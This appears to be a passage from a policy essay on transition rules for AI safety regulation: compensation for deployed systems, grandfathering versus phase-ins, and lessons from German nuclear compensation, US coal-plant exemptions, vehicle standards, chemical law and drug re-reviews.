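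E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, three of the country's four largest energy suppliers, challenged the law. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) held that a licence is not generally property, but that the constitution protects an owner's use of a licensed plant. The state had not expropriated the plants, because neither it nor anyone else had acquired them. But such a severe restriction had to be proportionate, which could require a settlement, whether money, extra time or something else.

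The companies received no compensation for losing the 12-year extension itself. They had done nothing to earn it, since parliament had granted it for reasons of energy policy, and they had held it too briefly to reorganise their businesses around it. The court accepted their objection that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German reactors, but held that parliament could respond to a change in how much risk the public would tolerate from such a hazardous technology.

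Two other losses did require a settlement. The first was electricity that Vattenfall and RWE had been allotted in 2002 but could no longer produce before their plants closed. *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the court's own summary, explains that Parliament had granted these allotments to make up for the first phase-out. They therefore deserved more protection than the extension. The loss was also harder to justify because competitors could use all of their allotments.

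The second was money that companies had invested because of the extension. RWE, for example, said it would have closed its Biblis A reactor in mid-2011 without further retrofitting if parliament had not extended the reactor's life. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the companies could not have expected parliament to abandon its policy "within the same legislative period". Even the strong public interest in closing the plants did not excuse the state from dealing with these losses.

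The court protected only investments made between the vote of 28 October 2010 and the ministry's notice of 16 March 2011. The governing parties had announced the extension a year before the vote, but companies that invested because of that announcement did so at their own risk. After the moratorium, companies could no longer claim to rely on the old law. A similar rule for AI would deny developers compensation for money they spent because a minister had promised a lenient law, and for money they spent after an official warning.

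The companies then waited more than four years for a settlement. Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but it could take effect only after the European Commission approved it under state aid rules, which limit government support for companies, or issued a binding statement that no approval was needed. The Commission's staff sent only an informal letter. In *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the court found that the law had never come into force. It also found the law inadequate because companies first had to try to sell their unused electricity rights without knowing what terms they would have to accept.

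In 2021 the German government agreed to pay about €2.428 billion, according to its *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. The environment ministry's summary of the terms, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, shows that €2.285 billion of this was for electricity the companies could no longer produce. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion of that and RWE €860 million, mostly at €33.22 per megawatt-hour. Only €142.5 million, about 6% of the total, was for investments made because of the extension. EnBW, which had not taken part in the 2016 case, received the largest share, €80 million.

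The companies agreed to end all their lawsuits. Clean Energy Wire reported that Friends of the Earth Germany welcomed the agreement but considered the payments much too high. It is hard to judge whether the amount was fair, because the companies were paid partly to end ten years of dispute.

### What investment treaties add

The settlement also ended a case that the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall had brought before arbitrators in Washington under the Energy Charter Treaty, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In investment treaties, countries promise to treat each other's investors fairly. If a country breaks that promise, arbitrators can order it to pay damages. Arbitrators do not have to follow earlier awards, so similar claims can end differently.

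Spain's cuts to support for renewable energy led to dozens of such claims. Spain set generous payments for solar power by decree in 2007, then reduced them in stages from 2010. In *Charanne* (2016), a Dutch and a Luxembourg company challenged the first cuts and lost. Most of the tribunal thought a decree open to every qualifying plant was not a specific commitment to these investors, and that registering a plant under the scheme did not make it one. They also thought a careful investor would have known from Spanish court rulings that the payments might change.

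The investors in *Eiser* (2017) challenged a later and far more drastic reform. Spain had abolished the original scheme and now paid existing plants what it considered a reasonable return for a standard plant. The tribunal accepted that a country may normally change its rules if it has made no specific commitment, but it awarded the investors €128 million because Spain had fundamentally changed the system they had relied on when investing. A review committee annulled the award in 2020 because one arbitrator had not disclosed his ties to the consulting firm that supplied the investors' damages expert. The annulment is therefore little indication of whether the tribunal was right about Spain. Other tribunals have also ordered Spain to pay over the same reform.

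Philip Morris was much less successful against Uruguay. In 2008 and 2009 Uruguay limited each cigarette brand to a single variety and required health warnings to cover 80% of the front and back of the packet. The company stopped selling seven of its 13 varieties and claimed about $22 million. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal rejected the claim and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. Uruguay had not promised to freeze its tobacco rules, and the tribunal held that sellers of harmful products should expect stricter rules. It gave the government considerable freedom to choose health measures in good faith. One arbitrator dissented on the single-variety rule, which he considered arbitrary.

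These cases suggest that an investor without a specific commitment needs to show a drastic change, and that even this may not be enough if the government is protecting health. A written promise would let the investor object to a smaller change. None of the three cases shows what happens when a country breaks a specific promise in order to protect patients.

Many AI developers could not use these treaties. A company cannot normally bring a treaty claim against its own country, and the Energy Charter Treaty covers only energy. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that an investor from one EU country cannot bring an arbitration claim under that treaty against another EU country.

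### What the hospital developer could claim

The developer would probably have to bear the $20 million cost of the retrofit. Under *Penn Central*, a US court would note that the developer keeps a working product in 300 hospitals and that a company selling medical software should expect new safety requirements. The German court also said that the right to property does not generally protect a business from changes in the rules for its market. A tribunal would probably treat the order as an ordinary health measure. The main exception would be if a public hospital system had agreed to cover the cost of new safety rules, in a contract like the construction agreement Souter cited.

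**The deployment.** The developer has not lost its $40 million as long as the agent stays in use. If the regulator shut it down permanently, the developer would lose less than the full amount. For example, if the money was meant to buy two years of service and one year has passed, about $20 million would remain unrecovered, or less if the next version could reuse some of the work.

A US court might still refuse to compensate the developer for that $20 million, as one did with the eagle-feather dealer. The developer would have a better argument in Germany, because the order would end a use of its property that the state had approved. But the German government paid for a change of policy when it had found no new fault in the reactors, whereas the hospital regulator has found a new fault in the agent. A German court would probably consider that fault a good reason to award little or nothing.

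**Lost profit** is usually harder to recover than money already spent. The German companies received nothing for the profits they had hoped to make from 12 more years of operation. Even in Glendale's case, where the government had broken a contract, the final award covered costs rather than lost profit.

A government that agrees to pay lost earnings has to avoid paying for the same loss twice. Suppose the developer expected $30 million in revenue from the remaining year and would have spent $5 million on running the agent. A shutdown costs it $25 million. That figure already includes the $20 million of deployment spending it had hoped to recover, so paying both amounts would give it $45 million for a $25 million loss. The German court likewise ruled out double compensation.

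**Confidential safety data.** Here the developer might have a good claim in the United States even if the order itself is lawful. Suppose the regulator published the developer's own test methods so that every maker of hospital agents could learn from the failure. *Monsanto* would support a claim for the lost value of any trade secrets if the statute guaranteed secrecy when the developer submitted the methods, but the claim would fail if the statute had warned that the regulator could publish safety data. The regulator could avoid most of the problem by publishing its own test results instead, since the fact that the agent reissues cancelled orders is hardly the developer's trade secret.

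### Paying when the law does not require it

A government may decide to pay for part of the retrofit even if no court would order it to. The best reason is speed. Each month without the safeguard causes $3 million in expected harm, and a developer could delay the order in court. Contributing $6 million in return for an agreement not to sue would be worthwhile if it avoided more than two months of delay. The government could also help hospitals pay for retraining, since they did not cause the fault and compensation for the developer would not reach them. In the EU, officials should check the state-aid rules before promising any money.

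The main objection to compensation is that it rewards companies for ignoring foreseeable risks. Perhaps the developer could have found the fault before launch by spending $1 million on tests on an unreliable network. If it expected the government to pay for a $20 million retrofit, it would have less reason to run those tests. A more careful competitor that had paid for them would get no compensation.

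This objection is convincing in the hospital example, because computer networks often fail and the developer was better placed than anyone to check what its agent would do when one did. The objection is much weaker against the payments in *Winstar*, because the banks had taken on enormous debts in exchange for the government's promise. It is also weaker for the German investments, since the government had encouraged them and then changed its mind within five months. In both cases, the companies were paying for a risk that the government had created or agreed to bear.

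Compensation is harder to decide when neither the developer nor the regulator could reasonably have found the failure before approval. Sharing the cost has some merit, especially if the developer discovered the problem itself. A company that must pay for the whole retrofit may be tempted to keep quiet about a failure, and a partial payment for prompt reporting would reduce that temptation. But the developer keeps the profits when its product works and can allow for future safety rules in its price, so I would be wary of making even this payment automatic.

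## Choosing between grandfathering, a phase-in and immediate application

The regulator can lawfully require the safeguard and probably owes the developer nothing for the retrofit. It still has to decide how soon the 300 hospitals already using the agent must have the safeguard. More time usually makes the change cheaper, but patients bear the risk until the safeguard is in place. The regulator has seven main choices, and it can combine some of them.

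- Immediate application makes existing systems comply at once. It prevents the most harm and treats old and new products alike, but it is expensive if developers have to rush the work or switch systems off.
- A phase-in lets developers plan the work and keep their systems running meanwhile. The EU used one for AI-generated content. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law-firm note, providers whose generators were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to mark the output.
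- A phase-in with interim limits also restricts what the system may do until the deadline. It suits a danger that the regulator can partly contain.
- An exemption until the next major change lets the developer add the safeguard when it is rebuilding the product anyway, which usually costs less. The EU AI Act uses this approach for many high-risk systems. Its preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity of use.
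- A permanent exemption makes sense if a change would cost a lot and achieve little.
- Individual waivers help when costs differ widely between companies, but the regulator has to examine every application.
- Payment lets the regulator insist on the safeguard now and moves some of the cost to taxpayers.

Companies tend to ask for more time to comply with new rules. In early 2026, DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European trade association, urged the EU in its paper *AI omnibus* to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules, arguing that companies could not realistically comply until the supporting infrastructure existed. If that is true, it is a good reason for delay, though a regulator could still limit how companies use the systems in the meantime.

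### The argument that relief makes companies careless

Economists have long debated whether governments should soften rule changes at all. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that they generally should not. A company that builds a factory may lose money because customers' tastes change, and the government does not normally compensate it. Kaplow thought the risk of a new law was much like the risk of changing tastes, and that markets would usually handle it better than the government would.

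Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compared legal change to floods to explain how relief affects incentives. People who expect the government to pay for flood damage will build too much on flood plains, because they keep all the profit in dry years and bear only part of the loss when it floods. Similarly, a company that expects relief from future safety rules will invest too much in products that may turn out to be dangerous. If it expects no relief, it has a reason to look for the danger before the regulator does.

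Suppose that before launch the hospital developer saw a 20% chance that a fault would later be discovered and require a $20 million retrofit at its expense. Its expected cost would be $4 million. It could instead run the $1 million of tests mentioned earlier and spend $5 million building in the safeguard if they revealed the fault. That would reduce its expected cost to $2 million, so testing would be worthwhile. But if the developer is confident that the regulator will exempt existing systems, its expected retrofit cost falls to zero and it saves money by not testing.

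Kaplow's reasoning can even support primary retroactivity. He argued that if a product was dangerous from the start, making the company pay for earlier harm as well gives it the right incentive. The hospital agent has always reissued cancelled orders when the network failed, so on this view the developer should also pay for last year's injuries. US law would usually prevent a regulator from imposing that liability through a new rule. Kaplow did not extend the argument to harm that arises only because circumstances change, such as interference with a technology that did not exist when the company launched its product.

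If the government does give relief, Kaplow prefers payment to an exemption, because the dangerous use then stops. An exemption lets that use continue and may leave the company better off than before, since its competitors must meet the new rule. A general delay is worse still, because it exempts new products too. A phase-in should therefore cover only systems already in use.

Kaplow acknowledged that all this assumes new rules are usually improvements. If a regulator often banned safe products, the fear of a ban would discourage companies from making them. Kaplow also said that readers had sometimes taken his 1986 article as more absolute than he intended.

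### Fairness, risk and trust

One argument for relief is that a developer should not have to pay because the regulator changed its mind. Kaplow considers arguments from reliance circular. People can reasonably expect relief only if governments normally give it, so their expectations cannot be used to decide whether governments should. He seems right about a general hope that the rules will stay the same. His objection is less convincing if an official made one company a specific promise, because the expectation then comes from the promise. Fairness to patients also matters, since they never agreed to bear extra risk to save the developer money.

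A different reply is that some companies cannot absorb a sudden loss. In a footnote to *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, Shavell (2008) agreed with Kaplow that companies did not need relief as a form of insurance because they could buy cover privately. He later looked for such cover and found that it barely existed. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, suggests that this is mainly because a new law affects every policyholder at once. An insurer that sells $1 billion of cover against a law with a 1% chance of passing needs the full $1 billion in reserve. For the same amount of cover against car theft, also with a 1% risk, $12 million would be enough, because only a small share of the cars would be stolen in any one year.

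Shavell concluded that if the people who must comply are averse to risk, the best new standard is somewhat weaker than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would suggest. Delays and exemptions can also reduce the burden on them. But he saw essentially no case for such relief when a publicly traded company faces a modest change, since its shareholders can spread their risks. The argument might help a start-up that a $20 million cost would bankrupt. Shavell also showed that a stricter standard may be right if the potential victims are averse to risk, as most hospital patients surely are.

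The last reply is that a government needs people to believe its promises. Logue (1996), in *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity, and the Benefits of Government Precommitment*, considered tax credits that encourage particular investments. Investors who have lost a promised credit will want a larger one next time, and Logue called the difference a "default premium". For example, if they see a 20% chance that the government will cancel a $100 credit before they receive it, it has to offer $125 to attract the same investment. He therefore argued that the government should guarantee that existing investments will keep such a credit if it is repealed.

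Logue limited this proposal to subsidies intended to change what people do, and an ordinary safety approval is not such a subsidy. The hospital regulator allowed the developer to sell its agent but did not pay it to do so. Kaplow also pointed out that people who expect the government to seize dangerous goods will acquire fewer of them, which is useful, whereas a policy of seizing all capital would discourage productive activity in general. The need for trust is therefore a good reason to keep specific promises, but a weak reason to exempt every approved system from new safety rules.

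### When old and new systems need different rules

Kaplow focused mainly on what companies do before a rule changes. Shavell's 2008 article adds a model of what is worth doing afterwards. In the model, nobody knows exactly how harmful an activity is until the second period. Some companies operate in both periods, while others start in the second. The best rule can differ between the two groups if the earlier companies bought precautions that last.

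Suppose a company already owns a device that keeps the risk of an accident at 7%. The accident turns out to cost $700,000, and a new device costing $20,000 would reduce the risk to 5%. Replacing the old device would prevent only $14,000 of expected harm, so the company should keep the old one. A company just starting out has no device, so it would get the whole benefit of the new one and should buy it. In general, if *h* is the harm, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the risks with the old and new devices, and *x* is the price of the new one, the existing company should keep its old device whenever *x* exceeds (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>) × *h*.

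The answer changes if the harm is large enough. If an accident would cost $900,000 and a $22,000 device cuts the risk from 7% to 4%, replacing the old equipment prevents $27,000 of expected harm and is worthwhile. But if removing the old equipment costs another $8,000, the company should keep it. If the company's next renovation reduces that extra cost to $1,000, it should install the new device then. This is the reasoning behind exemptions that end when the owner makes a major change.

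Precautions that people must repeat, such as inspecting a tank for leaks, don't justify an exemption, because last year's inspections don't affect the cost of this year's. This suggests that regulators can usually apply human review or monitoring requirements to both old and new AI systems. Requirements to change the software itself are more likely to justify treating old and new systems differently. So are requirements to change staff routines, since Shavell counted training as a lasting investment.

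Shavell thought his model answered Kaplow's objection. In his model, the regulator exempts a company only when the change would cost more than it achieves, so the exemption does not protect the company from a worthwhile rule. The exemption also would not make the company careless beforehand, he argued, because the regulator already decides which precautions the company must take. This second argument is doubtful for AI. Shavell conceded that exemptions could affect choices that regulators do not control. The hospital regulator approved the agent, for example, but the developer decided how thoroughly to test it on an unreliable network.

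### Working out the hospital example

The current version of the hospital agent has no safeguard, so a retrofit would bring the full benefit of $3 million a month. The only reason to treat it differently from the new version is that the safeguard costs $20 million to retrofit and $5 million to build in. The retrofit pays for itself in about 6.7 months ($20 million divided by $3 million), and the built-in safeguard in about 1.7 months. The current version has 12 months of use left, so both versions should have the safeguard. Different rules would make sense if the current version had only five months left.

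Suppose the developer now shows it could do the retrofit for $12 million if it had four months. Hospitals could also limit the agent during those months by having a pharmacist confirm its orders for the most dangerous drugs. Most hospitals said they lacked the staff to check every order for a year, but this would be a much smaller job. Assume the limits cost $1 million and halve the harm.

| Choice | Harm avoided over 12 months | Cost | Net benefit |
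|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt the current version | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Retrofit immediately | $36 million | $20 million | $16 million |
| Allow four months | $24 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| Allow four months with interim limits | $30 million | $13 million | $17 million |

Waiting four months saves $8 million on the retrofit but exposes patients to $12 million in expected harm, so a simple phase-in is worse than immediate application. Adding the interim limits avoids half of that harm for $1 million, which makes the phase-in slightly better than immediate application. Kaplow's work helps to explain why. The last steps towards an ideal rule usually achieve the least, so a weaker requirement now often does more good than the full requirement later.

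The phase-in's $1 million advantage is fragile. Immediate application would be better again if the limits prevented less than about 42% of the harm, or if the harm exceeded $3.5 million a month. The phase-in also saves the developer $8 million while exposing patients to $6 million in expected harm that an immediate retrofit would avoid. A regulator could reasonably reject that tradeoff, especially given Shavell's point about risk-averse victims.

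However, retrofitting 300 hospitals takes time. If the work takes 30 days, as in the order set out earlier, patients lose a month of protection and the net benefit of a quick retrofit falls to $13 million. The net benefit of the phase-in with limits would then be $4 million higher. If the developer proposed that phase-in with credible figures, a US regulator that rejected it would at least have to explain why.

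### Exemptions that keep old systems in use

The calculation for an exemption assumes that the developer will retire the current version after 12 months. But the exemption gives the developer a reason to keep that version longer, because the new one has to include a $5 million safeguard. If the developer waits 18 months to replace it, total expected harm rises from $36 million to $54 million, and patients bear the increase.

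An exemption can therefore become a mistake if it leads the developer to keep the current version in use for longer. Suppose that version had six months left, and a retrofit would cost $20 million and prevent $18 million in harm. An exemption would be slightly better. But if the exemption led the developer to keep the version for nine months, the harm would rise to $27 million, and the retrofit would have been worthwhile.

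Ending the exemption at the next major change does not solve this, since the developer can avoid making one. In Shavell's example, a factory gives up a useful staff cafeteria because spending that much on construction would end its exemption from a pollution rule. An AI developer might similarly put off an update that would make its product more accurate. Shavell also criticised the unlimited exemption that US law gave old power plants, because ageing plants cost more to maintain while pollution controls keep improving. A fixed end date is a better safeguard. In the hospital example, the regulator could end the exemption after 12 months whether or not the new version was ready.

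### The rush to release before a cut-off date

Exemptions can also encourage companies to release products early. Suppose the regulator announces in January that it will exempt hospital agents released before July. A competitor planning to launch in September could instead release its product in June without the safeguard. It would save $5 million, but if hospitals used its agent as widely as the first one, patients would face $36 million in expected harm over the next year. The rushed product might also have other faults that three more months of testing would have revealed.

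Critics have made this objection to the EU AI Act. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the timetable rewarded companies for releasing the riskiest systems early, because those systems have the most obligations to avoid. Vranken, of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, feared a race to market before late 2027. These predictions do not show that companies have rushed.

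The simplest remedy is to set the cut-off at the day the regulator first announces its plan. Shavell cites a Massachusetts zoning law that protects building permits issued before the first public notice of a hearing on the new rule, so a builder who reads the notice is too late to get a protected permit. Germany's constitutional court took a similar approach when it refused to protect nuclear investments made after the government announced its moratorium. An early cut-off would normally count only as secondary retroactivity, because it would govern how companies may use their systems after the rule takes effect.

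An early cutoff date leaves developers that launch between the announcement and the final rule unsure exactly what they must build. The regulator can reduce this uncertainty by publishing a draft of the requirement when it announces the date. It can also exempt only the hospitals already using a product, so that a company gains little by launching early and signing up customers later. Interim limits also help by making an exempt product less attractive to sell.

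### When averages are a poor guide

So far the hospital example has treated harm as a steady $3 million a month. A one-in-10,000 chance each month of a $30 billion disaster has the same average. If the current version had six months left, the calculation would again favour an exemption, because the average harm would be $18 million and the retrofit would cost $20 million. But few people would think it sensible for the regulator to accept a chance of about one in 1,700 of losing $30 billion in order to save $2 million.

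Average harm is a misleading measure here, partly because the probability is so uncertain. If the true chance were one in 1,000, the average harm would be $30 million a month, and a regulator could not discover that its estimate was wrong by waiting to count disasters. Liability would also give the developer too little reason to be careful, since it cannot lose more than it owns. Shavell assumed in his 2008 model that society cares only about average harm, but "mainly for analytical convenience".

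The risk of irreversible harm is also a reason to act before the evidence is complete. Shavell mentions economic work on irreversible decisions, which recommends not cutting down a forest until its value is clear. A regulator can lift a temporary restriction if the danger proves exaggerated, but it cannot bring back a patient who has died or recall every copy of a published model. Restrictions can also do lasting damage, as when the knee-implant maker went bankrupt after losing its clearance, so a precautionary restriction should have an early review date.

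### A table for choosing

The table below gives a starting point for each combination of facts. "Break-even" means the service life at which the harm avoided equals the cost of the retrofit. If more than one row seems to fit, the severity of the harm and whether anyone can undo it should count most. A firm promise usually affects how much time or money the developer gets, and rarely affects whether the regulator may require the safeguard.

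| Severity of harm | Reversible? | Retrofit cost | Remaining life | Earlier promise | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | No | Any | Any | Any | Restrict or stop use at once, with an early review |
| Serious | No | Below the harm avoided; waiting saves little | Beyond break-even | Ordinary approval | Immediate application |
| Serious | No | Below the harm avoided; waiting saves a lot | Beyond break-even | Ordinary approval | Phase-in with interim limits |
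| Serious | No | Below the harm avoided | Beyond break-even | Government agreed to bear the cost | Immediate application with payment |
| Moderate | Mostly | Waiting saves more than the harm it allows | Beyond break-even | Ordinary approval | Phase-in |
| Moderate | Mostly | Very different from one company to another | Varies | Ordinary approval | Phase-in with individual waivers |
| Moderate | Mostly | Above the harm avoided | Short of break-even | Ordinary approval | Exemption until the next major change, with a fixed end date |
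| Minor | Yes | Far above the harm avoided | Long, but never reaches break-even | Specific written assurance | Permanent exemption |

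## How grandfathering has worked for power plants, chemicals and medical devices

Governments have tried most of these choices on older technologies, and some of the exemptions have lasted long enough for economists to measure their effects. The best evidence comes from American coal-fired power plants. Congress expected the old ones to close within a few decades, but many were still running 40 years later. The records on chemicals and medical products are harder to interpret, but they suggest that a regulator needs a lot of staff and evidence to bring thousands of old products under a new rule.

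### The power plants that stayed open

In 1970 Congress set federal pollution limits for new power plants and left existing ones largely to the states. In 1977 it added New Source Review, which requires a company to get a permit before building a major source of pollution. For a coal plant, the permit effectively required a scrubber to remove sulphur dioxide, which contributes to acid rain and lung disease, from the exhaust. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million, so the exemption for existing plants was valuable. Congress exempted them because it thought it was unfair to change the rules after they were built (Hsu, 2006) and cheaper to install controls during construction.

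Legislators did not expect the exemption to matter for long, because they thought a plant lasted about 30 years. The law also requires an old plant to meet the standards for new ones if its owner makes a major change that increases its emissions. Routine maintenance doesn't count.

Improvements to a plant could also trigger a review. An upgrade that saves fuel makes a plant cheaper to run, so its owner will probably run it more, and its projected yearly emissions may rise. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, points out that such an upgrade can trigger a review even if dirtier plants nearby would run less as a result, reducing pollution across the region. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, describe a case from 2000 in which Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with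 a more efficient design. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency ruled that this was a major modification, and the company eventually agreed not to run the plant harder than before.

Owners could also rebuild a plant piece by piece and call the work maintenance. By the late 1980s, some of Duke Energy's exempt plants were so worn out that they were often or always out of service. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, at several times the original cost of the generating units. In 1999 the US government sued seven utility companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work at old plants, some of it done 15 to 20 years earlier.

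*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the exemption reduced a coal boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. This implies that about four of every 100 exempt boilers would have closed each year without the exemption, but fewer than two did. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or roughly 48 days. The additional sulphur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion of damage a year.

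The exempt boilers were older, so a simple comparison would have confused the effects of exemption and age. The researchers adjusted for age, size, location and other pollution rules. The timing of the law also helped, because it covered large utility boilers from 1977 but smaller commercial and industrial ones only from the 1980s. The researchers had to assume that exempt and regulated boilers faced similar demand and competition. Their cost estimate is much less certain than the direction of the effect. An earlier version of the paper, *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022), put the damage at up to $65 billion a year.

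That version also reports that more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018. This figure is weaker evidence on its own, because utilities had other reasons to keep old plants. Bushnell and Wolfram mention complaints that state regulators allowed too low a return on new investment, which would have discouraged utilities from building new plants. But Bialek and colleagues found that the exemption had less effect in states with their own strict sulphur rules. This suggests that interim limits on exempt products can reduce the incentive to keep them.

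### Whether the exemption increased pollution

Keeping old plants open longer does not necessarily raise pollution, because their replacements might have been dirty too. Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, examined this by modeling an owner's yearly decisions about whether to replace a boiler, what type to build, whether to add a scrubber or buy cleaner coal, and how hard to run the plant. He fitted the model to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. The model covers the 1970 limits, from which 87% of the boilers were exempt in 1985.

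When Heutel removed the exemption from 1985 onward in his model, emissions in 1995 were 60% lower. He then kept the exemption but made the standard for new boilers 10% stricter. Owners replaced fewer old boilers, as critics of grandfathering would predict, but emissions still fell by about 10%. Most of the cancelled replacements would have been coal boilers, which are dirtier than new gas or oil ones.

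The 60% estimate depends heavily on how Heutel represented the law. He modeled it as a charge on pollution per unit of fuel, which he considered closest to the actual limits. When he instead used a charge on total pollution, ending the exemption cut emissions by only about 5%, because owners could comply by running their plants less. The simulation can explain how owners might respond, but nobody observed the industry without the exemption. Heutel also could not rule out that some utilities had bargained for exempt status, which would bias his estimates.

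Older studies also had mixed results. One study that Stavins reviewed found that environmental regulation had increased the age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but it mostly found no significant effect of plant age on emissions. A study of commercial printers and paint makers found no significant effect of regulation on the age of their facilities. The harm from exempting old equipment therefore seems to vary a good deal between industries.

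### Whether the trigger discouraged improvements

Utilities argued that strict enforcement of the modification trigger would stop them from making old plants more efficient. Bushnell and Wolfram tested this by comparing plants without scrubbers, which had a lot to lose from triggering a review, with plants that already had them. From 1998 to 2002, when enforcement was toughest, the plants without scrubbers cut capital spending by 6.1% relative to the others. The result was statistically significant in only one version of the main analysis. Their 2012 article, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, again found lower investment but no discernible effect on emissions or other inputs, such as fuel.

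The comparison is imperfect because the plants with scrubbers were newer and larger, and a national market in sulphur permits started in the same decade. Poor maintenance may also take more than a few years to affect a plant. But the utilities' warnings look exaggerated, and the lawsuits may have done some good. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2009), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, found that just before the lawsuits, emissions fell by about 10% at plants with a substantially higher risk of being sued.

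From 2002 the government let power plant owners do more work on their plants without losing the grandfathering exemption. A 2003 rule allowed equipment replacements costing up to 20% of the plant's capital cost in a year, but a court struck it down in 2006. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, accept that the looser policy encouraged some useful modernisation, but argue that it discouraged other modernisation that would have happened anyway. They conclude that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness to owners does not justify such exemptions.

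That seems right, because a loose trigger lets owners rebuild an old plant indefinitely. A fixed end date would have prevented this. According to *Billboards and Big Utilities*, two senators introduced bills in October 1998 to bring the exempt generating units under New Source Review. One bill would have done so within ten years, but Congress passed neither.

Owners of existing plants gained the most, because they avoided paying for scrubbers while any competitor building a new plant had to pay for one. Stavins argues that established companies often support strict standards for new plants for this reason. People living downwind of the old plants lost, as did companies that might have built cleaner ones. Those companies had little influence in Congress because many did not exist yet.

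### Old cars and stricter standards for new ones

Standards for new cars can have a similar effect. If pollution controls make new cars more expensive, some people keep their old ones, and used cars become more valuable and worth repairing. In 1982, the economist Howard Gruenspecht estimated the size of this effect for the US carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide standards that applied to new cars from 1981.

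According to Stavins, Gruenspecht found that the stricter standards reduced new-car sales by 2 to 5% over the first five years. As a result, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxides fell throughout. But by 1990, carbon monoxide would be 4.5% lower and hydrocarbons 15% lower than without the standards. Gruenspecht also considered paying owners $250 to scrap 15-year-old cars, which gave better results than the standards alone.

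Gruenspecht calculated these effects from estimates of how sales and scrapping respond to prices, not from measurements of air quality. The recession of the early 1980s also reduced car sales, so a simple before-and-after comparison could have overstated the effect of the standards. Owners of used cars gained because their cars were worth more, while buyers of new cars paid for the controls.

Later work supports the basic mechanism. Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, found that when used-car values rise 10%, owners scrap about 7% fewer cars. In their model of fuel-economy standards, this delay in scrapping cancels 13 to 16% of the expected fuel savings. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, a study of exhaust standards, suggests that higher registration fees for dirty vehicles would do more good than stricter standards for new ones. Such fees would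 reach the old vehicles, which cause most of the pollution, without banning them.

### Sixty-two thousand chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA power to regulate industrial chemicals, but about 62,000 were already in use when the agency began its reviews. Companies could keep making these without first showing that they were safe. Anyone introducing a new chemical had to notify the agency at least 90 days in advance.

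The EPA could still restrict any old chemical that posed an unreasonable risk, but it had difficulty proving the risk. To make a company test a chemical, the agency generally had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that people were exposed to large amounts of it, and it often lacked the data to show either. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the original chemicals. The EPA had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals since 1976, and Congress had ordered the restrictions on one of those groups, PCBs, in the Act itself.

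The EPA's biggest attempt to use its power to restrict existing chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act failed in court. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned almost all products containing asbestos. The Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), partly because the agency had not shown that a ban was the "least burdensome" way to reduce the risk, as the Act required. The EPA did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under that power until 2019, when it stopped shops from selling paint strippers containing methylene chloride to consumers.

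In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" test from the Toxic Substances Control Act and told the EPA to review existing chemicals in order of priority, with deadlines. The agency must now ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical is too risky, though it considers cost when choosing how to regulate it. It can order tests more easily, and it must make a safety finding before a new chemical goes on sale. In 2024 it banned the last type of asbestos that American companies still imported, but gave some chlorine factories up to 12 years to stop using it.

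The reform did not remove the backlog. The law requires the agency to have at least 20 reviews of high-priority chemicals under way at a time, and each should take about three years. At that pace, the agency would need 1,500 years to review 10,000 chemicals, so its choice of which ones to review first matters a great deal.

The small number of restrictions before 2016 doesn't show how many dangerous chemicals escaped, because nobody had tested most of the chemicals. Many were probably harmless, companies withdrew some voluntarily, and other laws covered some of the risks. The later restrictions can't all be credited to the reform, since governments with different priorities were also in office. Makers of existing chemicals clearly benefited from the original Act, but their advantage over newcomers was smaller than in the power industry because a company could usually submit a new chemical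 without running safety tests first.

### Reopening old drug approvals in bulk

Congress treated old drugs much more strictly. From 1938, companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required evidence that drugs worked. After a two-year delay, this requirement also covered drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938.

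The FDA could not examine all these drugs alone, so in 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences to organise expert panels. The panels reviewed similar drugs together and rated each medical claim. If a panel doubted a claim, the manufacturer could submit better evidence. By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of the 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective.

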